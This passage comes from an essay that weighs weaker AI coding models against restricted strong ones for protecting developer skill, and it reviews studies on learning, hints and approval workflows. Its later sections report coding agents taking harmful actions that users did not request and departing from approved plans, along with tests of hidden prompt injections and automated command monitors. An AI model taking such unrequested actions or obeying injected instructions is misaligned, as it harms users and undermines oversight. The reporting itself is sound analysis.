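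The main weakness is that the students with ChatGPT also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24, so Bergh and Vassar can't tell whether the students remembered less because they thought less or because they finished sooner. Their quiz scores per minute of work were slightly higher than the others', which gives some support to Goedecke's argument about volume. Remembering a line of code is also different from being able to debug it, and a professional who can look up the line may not need to remember it.

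Similar studies have had mixed results. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier trial in which beginners learning Python wrote better code with AI and did not remember significantly less a week later. Oertel and colleagues cite two small studies in which AI made no clear overall difference to how well programmers understood the code, though some ways of using it were associated with better understanding than others.

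### Years of practice on Codeforces

These experiments can't reproduce the years it takes to develop a skill. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Programmers use the website to solve practice problems and compete for a rating. It doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised. Someone who submits a model's solution is more likely to succeed on the first try, makes fewer attempts per problem and seldom resubmits a quick fix after a failure.

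Yao then separated users who had competed in the finals of two international contests from those who had not. Contestants must qualify for the finals, and both contests ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Among the non-finalists, users who showed stronger signs of AI use after the release of ChatGPT improved less. Signs one standard deviation stronger were associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. Among the finalists, there was no clear relationship between signs of AI use and improvement.

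Among finalists in the university contest who started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those who shifted more towards AI-like practice tended to do better in the contest itself. Yao attributes this to qualifying rounds without AI, which exclude many people who use AI to replace practice rather than support it. The finalists who show signs of AI use are therefore mostly people who learn from it.

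This explanation fits the results but rests on indirect evidence. Practice habits did not change sharply when the AI tools came out, and Yao found that newer and older users differed most on hard problems that AI handled badly, not on the easy ones it could solve. Something other than AI may explain part of the pattern. The contrast between finalists and others only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) and depends partly on which users stayed active, so Yao calls it "suggestive". The contest result comes from 67 people, each of whom shared a score with two teammates. The 6% fall in the rate of improvement is modest, since these users were still getting better.

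### Performance with AI and skill without it

Fan explains why AI companies' records of millions of conversations can't show what delegation does to a developer's skill, even though they contain far more data than an experiment with 52 people. A usage record shows the task, roughly how the person worked with the model, and the result, but not what that person could have done alone before or after. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap, because the records show people using their existing stock of skill but not whether they are forming more.

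Performance with an assistant and skill without it can move in opposite directions. In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students that Fan cites, those with a GPT-4 assistant scored 48% higher than the others on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without it. Someone who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that the assistant helped students learn. A version that gave hints largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

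Anthropic's data on Claude Code have the same limitation. They show that expertise still helps, but most of the experts probably developed their skill before coding agents existed, so their success isn't evidence that today's beginners will reach the same level.

Fan is equally cautious about concluding that AI is eroding skill across the population, because the experiments that measure unaided ability are small and short, and most involve students.

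There is even less evidence that people lose skills they already have. The most cited example comes from medicine. After clinics introduced AI into colonoscopy, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that this comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of AI from other changes.

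Yao cites two studies that suggest otherwise. Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled customers faster during its outages than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but their results were more often either good or poor, so AI may have helped some of them learn and replaced learning for others. These studies give little reason to think that an experienced developer who delegates some work will soon be unable to check it. The risk seems greater for people who are still learning and for experienced developers who move to an unfamiliar system.

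### When everyone's learning depends on everyone else's

Besides their own skill, developers rely on what others have worked out and written down, such as forum answers, bug reports and accounts of why a design failed. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines how AI might affect this shared knowledge.

In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular situation. When people make an effort to learn, they solve their own problem and add a little to general knowledge. They have little reason to consider the second benefit, because it goes mostly to others. An AI that gives accurate advice about each person's situation replaces some of their effort, so less general knowledge accumulates. If people cut their effort sharply enough in response and the AI's accuracy passes a threshold,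 general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice about each situation remains good. Welfare can therefore be highest at an intermediate level of accuracy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a threshold can arise. Let *K* be the level of shared knowledge, with a maximum of 1, and let *a* be the share of situation-specific questions that the AI answers correctly. A person's effort *e* helps with the remaining questions and costs *e*²/2. The value of the person's decisions, after subtracting the cost of effort, is

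*K* × (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*) − *e*²/2

which is highest when *e* = *K*(1 − *a*). Suppose that a tenth of shared knowledge goes out of date each year, and that people replace it by an amount equal to a quarter of their effort. Each year the loss is 0.1*K* and the gain is 0.25*K*(1 − *a*), so shared knowledge can last only if the AI's accuracy is 60% or less.

The value of decisions is 0.5 without AI and 0.68 with an AI that is right 60% of the time. Raising accuracy to 70% increases the value to about 0.75 at first, so a trial lasting a few months would favour the more accurate AI. But shared knowledge then shrinks by 2.5% a year. By the fourth year, people are worse off than with the 60% AI, and after about 28 years half of the shared knowledge is gone.

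The collapse depends heavily on how people respond. If everyone in the example put in 0.1 more units of effort out of interest or professional habit, shared knowledge would not decline with the 70% AI. Goedecke's objection about individual learning also applies to shared knowledge. With the more accurate AI, people put in 0.3 units of effort per task instead of 0.4, so they would add just as much to shared knowledge if they completed a third more tasks. The example also assumes that only people add to shared knowledge, but coding agents can write documentation and record the causes of bugs. It is uncertain whether they record anything that other people or models couldn't easily work out again.

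This argument supports limiting everyone's AI, not one developer's decision to use a weaker model, even though it is the only argument here in which the AI's accuracy itself reduces learning. A developer who gives up the best model takes on all the disadvantages and adds almost nothing to what the profession knows. A team might gain more, since its members rely on one another's knowledge of the same system, but it could also get much of the benefit by having them write up what they learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that better sharing of human knowledge always increases welfare and makes a collapse less likely.

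### Whether a weaker model protects skill

These experiments with programmers compared AI with no AI, or one way of using a model with another, but none compared a stronger model with a weaker one. The claim that a weaker model protects skill is therefore an inference. It holds only if people do more of the thinking themselves when the model is weaker and this thinking builds skill.

There is some evidence for the second part. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which most of them could buy hints from an AI. The hints were always correct, and some people had to pay nearly twice as much for them as others. Those with cheap hints asked for about seven on average, and those with expensive hints about three. Between the first and last rounds, people with no AI improved by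 1.95 correct placements per minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66 and those with cheap hints by 1.32.

These differences between the groups are small and could be due to chance. In a more detailed analysis, people who worked alone longer before asking for help improved more, while the number of hints they asked for made no difference. That result is a correlation, since people chose how long to try.

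Like an expensive hint, a weaker model makes asking for help less attractive. But Wu and colleagues discouraged people from asking while keeping every hint correct, and they leave the effect of the AI's accuracy to future research. If the benefit comes from trying first, a developer could get it with a strong model by waiting to ask.

Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters varied the AI's accuracy, and Yao says the recruiters with a high-quality AI stopped improving. However, the recruiters had the AI's advice throughout, so the experiment can't show how well they would have chosen candidates without it.

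Evidence on whether people think more with a weak model is not encouraging. Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning mode turned off, and still found that people understood the resulting code less well than their own. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, which was also far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Weak models can therefore reduce learning too, although a stronger one might have reduced it further. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model might leave developers with a poorer understanding of the code because it would need less correction, but its code might also be easier to follow because it would be closer to what they expected.

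One of their tasks, a grade calculator, could have helped settle this. The model failed it on the first attempt in all ten of their own tests, so participants probably had to step in. If failures keep people engaged, participants should have understood that program better than the other code they wrote with the model. But the analysis didn't examine whether the effect of using the model differed between tasks.

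How developers respond to a failure probably affects their skill more than how often the model fails. They get practice at debugging when they work out why the code is wrong, but little when they paste the error back and ask for another attempt. A weaker model gives them more occasions to do either. Six of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed described getting stuck in loops of repeated attempts, which left them with neither working code nor a better understanding of the problem.

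A stronger model may also be the better teacher. The people who learned most with AI tended to ask for explanations, which are useful only if they are right. Lyton needed a separate session with a model to learn what the confusion between atoms and strings meant. A beginner who gets a confident but wrong answer to such a question may learn something false, and unlearning it could take longer than learning the right answer.

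Beginners have the most left to learn, so by this argument they should benefit most from a weaker model. But they are also the worst at catching its mistakes, as they were in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Missed mistakes hardly matter in a beginner's exercises, but a junior developer who uses a weaker model on a company's live system may learn more and also let through more faults.

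The size of the effect on skill also matters. In the earlier illustration, the frontier model is safer as long as the developer catches more than 20% of its errors. Suppose a developer starts by catching 80% of them, loses 15% of this ability every year while using the frontier model, and would lose none with the smaller one. The smaller model becomes safer after about eight and a half years. If the developer starts at 30% because of inattention, it becomes safer after about two and a half years. No study gives a yearly rate of loss, so the 15% is only an example. If skill declines equally with both models, the developer who started at 80% is always safer with the frontier model.

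### Skills that may no longer matter

Preserving a skill is worthwhile only if somebody will need it. Goedecke points out that companies pay software engineers to deliver working code, not to learn. He thinks engineers may have to spend perhaps a fifth of their time studying their systems, much as doctors attend courses. Shen and Tamkin expect some skills to become less important, such as remembering a function's exact syntax. A developer who uses a weaker model to stay in practice at syntax may be giving up accuracy for little benefit.

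It is less clear that developers can do without debugging and reading code. If more of them mostly test AI-written code instead of reading every line, as antirez does, they will need less skill at reading and more at deciding what to test. They will still need to know what the system is supposed to do, because a model that gets the requirements wrong can repeat the error in its tests.

Yao argues that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but not where it is weak or absent. Developers can't count on keeping the same model. The Go developer whose employer allowed only older models had to go back to checking code line by line, and still had the skills to do it. Someone who had learned to program only with the newest models would have faced the same false alarms and been less able to recognise them.

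How much skill a developer should keep therefore depends on the work. If nobody will maintain a prototype, its developer may not need to understand the code. For a payment system, at least one person should be able to find a fault when the model can't. The team can check this by occasionally asking that person to diagnose an old bug without AI.

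## Restricting a strong model instead of choosing a weaker one

A developer who worries about missed mistakes or fading skills can keep the strongest model and limit what it does. The fifth premise of the argument for weaker models is that switching to a weaker model works better. Whether it does depends largely on the limit. The developer can ask for hints instead of code, approve the model's plans and commands, use it only as a reviewer, or supervise the design while the model writes the code.

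### Hints instead of answers

The high-school trial in which students with GPT-4 did better in practice and worse on the exam also tested a restricted version of the same model. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of students who practised maths after a lesson and then took an exam without help. One group practised with books and notes, another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

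Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice than the group using books, and about the same on the exam. The restriction largely prevented the loss of learning seen with GPT Base but did not improve learning.

The two versions also differed in accuracy. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions, whereas GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of hints from the effect of accuracy. It does show that frequent mistakes don't always keep people thinking, because most students with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it, right or wrong. Programmers may do better, since they can run the code to check it.

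Students with GPT Base also believed they had learned as much as the group without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, even high achievers who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. People who don't notice that they are learning less have little reason to restrict their own use of AI.

*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial with programmers, most of them first-year undergraduates, who learned algorithms with one of three assistants based on the same model. The first was an ordinary chatbot. The second acted as a teacher and would not write complete solutions. The third, AI Cosmos, also withheld solutions but included a workbench where students could write, run and debug their own code. A week after training, everyone attempted two new problems. Experts judged whether the programs properly implemented the right algorithm,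 without knowing which assistant each person had used.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Teacher | Teacher with workbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Average score out of 100 | 61.5 | 49.8 | 68.0 |
| Problems mastered, out of two | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Share of programs earning any credit that showed mastery | 45% | 32% | 68% |

The differences in average score could be due to chance. The workbench group mastered more problems than the teacher group (p = 0.024), but its lead over the ordinary chatbot group is less certain. The AI Cosmos team also ran the trial. The results include only 54 of the 100 people who took the first test, and some of the others already knew the material.

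If the pattern is real, withholding answers isn't enough. Students who had only the teacher chatbot did no better than those whose chatbot would write everything. The students who did better also had somewhere to build and repair a program. In a companion trial with 111 students preparing for a law exam, a simple instruction to act as a teacher again had no clear effect. AI Cosmos, which put students into structured conversations with several AI characters, raised their scores by 22.8 points, compared with 15.7 for the ordinary chatbot. Four weeks later the lead had shrunk, and with 18 people per group it could have been due to chance.

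Hints can also annoy people enough that they switch to another tool. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) gave 132 programming students one of four assistants based on GPT-4o. All four withheld complete solutions, but two gave short explanations and two replied only with questions. Students rated one of the questioning assistants, which could see their code, least helpful for finishing the tasks. Seven of its 30 users (23%) turned to another chatbot during the study, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. Afterwards, this group explained a bug correctly 48% of the time, compared with 67% for those who got explanations from an assistant that could see their code. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results show no sign that the strictest limit taught the most.

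None of these trials included a weaker model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review of many studies, offers the closest comparison. It found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used ChatGPT-4. One suggested reason is that the tasks rarely needed the newer model's abilities. Both models are old, and comparing separate studies is a rough method, but the result does not support the idea that a weaker model protects learning.

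### Learning modes in coding tools

Developers can get a version of this restriction by changing a setting. Claude Code has an Explanatory style, where the agent does the task as usual and adds short notes explaining each choice. Anthropic's *Output styles* also describes a Learning style, where the agent writes the routine code but leaves a few lines for the developer wherever there is a real design decision.

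If the task is to accept card payments, the agent might write everything except the part that decides what to do when the bank doesn't reply. It marks the gap with a `TODO(human)` comment, explains what to consider, and waits for the developer to fill it. It then comments on the developer's code and continues. Both styles produce longer responses, which use more tokens, and the Learning style also takes the developer's time.

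ChatGPT's study mode, introduced in July 2025, replaces direct answers with guiding questions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, points out that nobody has evaluated whether study mode or Claude Code's styles improve understanding. Claude Code's Learning style resembles the more successful arrangement in the AI Cosmos trial, because the developer writes code that has to run. But the developer writes only a few lines, and may understand those without understanding the hundreds of lines around them.

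People with a good reason to learn may not need a special mode. In the latest version of their experiment, Contractor and Reyes classified how students used ChatGPT while studying for a test. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it mainly as a tutor, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. The test gave these students a reason to learn, which a developer with a deadline may not have. Osmani warns in *Don't Outsource the Learning* that a coding agent's default settings serve only to get the task done.

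### A suggestion tool and an agent

Restricting what the model may do to the code limits it more than changing how it talks. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 students to work on similar problems with two tools. GitHub Copilot suggested code and answered questions, while OpenHands, an agent, could edit files and run programs by itself. All the students already used Copilot regularly, and none had used an agent.

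The students solved 60% of the tasks with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Successful solutions took 12.5 minutes of the student's time with the agent and 25 with Copilot, but waiting for the agent to finish made the total time about the same. Many students spent a long time setting up each project when using Copilot, while the agent did the setup itself. However, 55% of students said they understood Copilot's output better, and on average students preferred to keep using Copilot. The difference in understanding is self-reported and could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

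One student explained that with Copilot, which has less freedom than the agent, "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand" the changes. The argument for weaker models is the same, but here the restricted tool could run on an equally strong model. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Copilot's users could choose that model or one of three others that Chen and colleagues considered about as good. The students' choice of model may still explain part of the difference in results.

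In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared two programming tools that both used GPT-4.1, and tested understanding directly. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One tool was an agent that edited the students' files and let them accept or reject each edit. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, so students had to write the program or adapt the snippets. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and added features to it with only the chatbot to help.

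Students with the agent finished more of the game in less time than those with the chatbot, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. That gap would put the average agent user at or below about the 21st percentile of the chatbot group. Agent users were slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started with a more complete game. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the chatbot group did better. Agent users who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

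This is the best evidence that a developer can protect understanding without changing models. The drawback is unfinished work, which people may not accept. Students who had used the agent said they understood their code less well but still preferred agents for their speed and ease.

The experiment also gives some support for using a cheaper model. If a strong model is allowed to offer only five generic lines at a time, it loses most of its advantage, and a small model could probably supply such snippets almost as well. The strong model is a better choice if the limit varies with the task. For example, a developer could write the pricing rules by hand and let the agent install the packages, since setting up a project teaches little about how the program works.

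### Approving plans and commands

A developer can also let the agent do the work but require approval at certain points. Before August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

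Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, which uses an automated check instead of human approval, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

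The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but with all the interruptions of manual approval. A smaller model with manual approval would do as little damage as a strong model with the automated check only if it attempted about an eighth as many dangerous commands. Nothing suggests that smaller models are that much more careful, and a developer could use an automated check with them too.

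Anthropic sells Claude Code and earns more when agents run for longer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful. But if careful developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, auto mode would still catch far more. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, though those users had chosen their own settings and a model judged the harm.

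Anthropic also commissioned tests of hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, including Sonnet 5, which belonged to a lower tier than the other two. Without the automated check, the average success rate was 0.09%. Moving down a tier would have made no difference, at least on this test.

The automated check tests whether a command is dangerous, not whether the code is correct. It would let an agent write `total > 50` when the rule should be "£50 or more", because saving that line does no harm until customers use the shop. Developers who no longer approve each command themselves still have to review the code, and Anthropic still recommends that they personally review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

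People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans are less frequent than prompts and contain choices that a developer may have opinions about. A rejection could also be a request for a small revision. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that breaking work into small steps helps only if each step gives the developer something to decide, such as whether one finished feature follows the refund rules.

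Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *Waypoint* cites interviews with experienced developers who sometimes treated the plan as a substitute for the finished work, assumed the agent had followed it, and reviewed the code less. Plans can also leave out important choices. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes extra reviews for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that check for decisions the plan left open, departures from the plan, and conclusions without enough evidence. On five research tasks, Codex told the user about the main problem only when these reviews were added. The researchers adapted those tasks from known problems, so the result doesn't show how often the reviews would help in ordinary work.

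Developers no longer have to build most of these limits themselves. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents, notes that Codex now has a planning mode and an automated permission check much like Claude Code's. Limiting access to passwords and live data takes more effort at the start, but it still works when the developer isn't paying attention.

### Dividing the work

The strongest model can also review code it didn't write. Boykis writes the first version herself and has an agent review it, which keeps her in practice at making design decisions and leaves her with code she knows well. Oertel and colleagues found that people miss fewer bugs in code they wrote by hand, but writing it takes longer.

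Asking a model to review code can become another form of delegation, as it may have for the lowest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's quiz. Boykis may avoid this because she solves the problem herself before the agent sees it, then judges each of its comments herself.

Alternatively, a smaller model can write and a strong one can review, which is roughly how Bobby Digital uses Sonnet and Opus. Suppose, as before, that the smaller model makes mistakes in 20 out of 100 changes. In the reviews of Django changes, Opus at high effort caught 55% of the wrong ones (30 of 55). At that rate, it would miss about 9 of the smaller model's 20 mistakes. A developer who caught 80% of the remaining mistakes would let through 1.8, compared with 4 without the strong reviewer.

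That gain depends on the developer staying alert. The strong model will probably have removed the easier mistakes, and its approval may make the code seem safer. If the developer then caught only half of the remaining mistakes, 4.5 would get through, more than without the strong model's review. The developer has to catch at least 56% of them for that review to help.

A strong model can also review code written by another session of the same model. If it catches the same 55%, the review removes the same share of each writer's mistakes, and the frontier model is again the safer writer as long as the developer catches more than 20% of what remains. Dividing the work between the two models makes a difference if the strong model is worse at recognising its own mistakes. If it catches only 20% of them, four remain, and the developer would have to catch 55% of those to let through only 1.8.

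So the case for having a smaller model write the code depends on whether a strong model overlooks its own misunderstandings more often than a smaller model's. That is plausible, but the reviews of Django changes didn't test it.

### Supervising the design

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, proposes letting the model write all of the code while the developer supervises the ideas behind it. He argues that nobody can carefully review 5,000 lines a day, and that reading them takes time away from testing and deciding what the software should do. He also finds that models write good code line by line but are weaker at large design choices, so line-by-line review focuses a developer's attention where it is least needed.

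He tells the model what design he wants, then questions it and tests the result. For Redis, he would prefer to spend his reviewing time on a document that describes each data structure in plain language, so that anyone changing the code starts from the right idea. He used this approach for DwarfStar, a program that runs language models on a user's own computer. AI wrote all of the code for two such models, and when he compared it with other programs that do the same job, he found more errors in some of those programs.

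DwarfStar could be compared with other existing programs, which isn't possible for much business software. A shop's refund rules may be written down in only one ticket, and a model that misreads that ticket may repeat the mistake when it explains the design. A developer who supervises the design has to check it independently, for example by testing a refund personally.

The approach also needs a strong model, because a developer who no longer reads the code relies on the model to get each line right. A weaker model would leave more small errors for the tests to find. If antirez is right about where models are weak, design supervision uses a frontier model's accuracy more fully than any other limit does, but it gives the developer little practice at reading code.

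Boykis has the opposite concern. She felt she was losing control over the code she produced with agents, so she deliberately slows herself down. She waits twenty minutes before using the agent, has it choose between two approaches and criticise the one it rejects, discusses its proposals with another person, and rebuilds basic data structures for practice. She accepts that this cancels the short-term gain in speed but says it makes her better at using the tool.

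Neither reports how many faults occurred, so their experience can't settle which method produces safer software. They disagree more about daily work than about learning. antirez is unsure whether design supervision suits young programmers, who may not yet be able to form a mental model of a system. He thinks they should learn by writing a small interpreter, database or hash table, which is close to what Boykis does to stay in practice. His own ability to judge a design comes from long experience of writing code by hand. A developer could therefore spend some hours each week on such practice and supervise only the design in paid work, using a strong model throughout.

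### Whether people keep to their limits

Advocates of weaker models can reply that most of these limits depend on willpower, whereas a small model, as Lyton argues, forces the discipline. Boykis has to decide to wait twenty minutes with every new problem, probably when she is busiest, but someone who switches to a small model decides only once.

There is evidence that people do abandon limits. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Claude Code's learning styles are even easier to drop, because one short command changes the style. Anthropic also states that the style is only an instruction to the model, so "nothing enforces it".

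But changing models is just as easy. Ford gave in and used R1 before finishing a post in praise of worse tools. Some programming students opened another chatbot when their assistant wouldn't give them what they wanted. Eastwood and colleagues were studying restrictions, but a frustrating weak model gives its users a similar reason to leave, especially if a better one is easy to open.

A weak model may also fail to make developers do the thinking that matters. The maths students copied answers from an assistant that was wrong half the time, and a developer can likewise paste an error message back into a weak model without investigating it.

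Limits last longer when somebody other than the user controls them. *Vibe Coding* describes a 90-day programme at Amazon that required two reviewers and a formal approval step for changes to about 335 critical systems. Administrators can set Claude Code's permission mode for a whole organisation. Anthropic recommends using a hook for anything that must always happen. A hook is a small program that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work, so a team could use one to stop the agent from finishing until the tests have run. Reviewers may still approve changes carelessly, but employers can measure this by planting known errors.

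An employer can also ban strong models, as the Go developer's employer did. A ban lasts too, but it removes the models' help from every task, including the reviews and difficult debugging where developers most want it. A rule requiring a second reviewer for payment code affects only that code.

The weaker model keeps its advantage for a developer who works alone and breaks every self-imposed rule within a week, but doesn't go back to the stronger model. Such people may exist, and Lyton may be one of them in personal projects. To find out how common they are, researchers could assign some developers a smaller model and others a learning mode on a frontier model, and leave both groups free to switch. After six months, they could check who had kept their assigned setup and which group found more planted defects.
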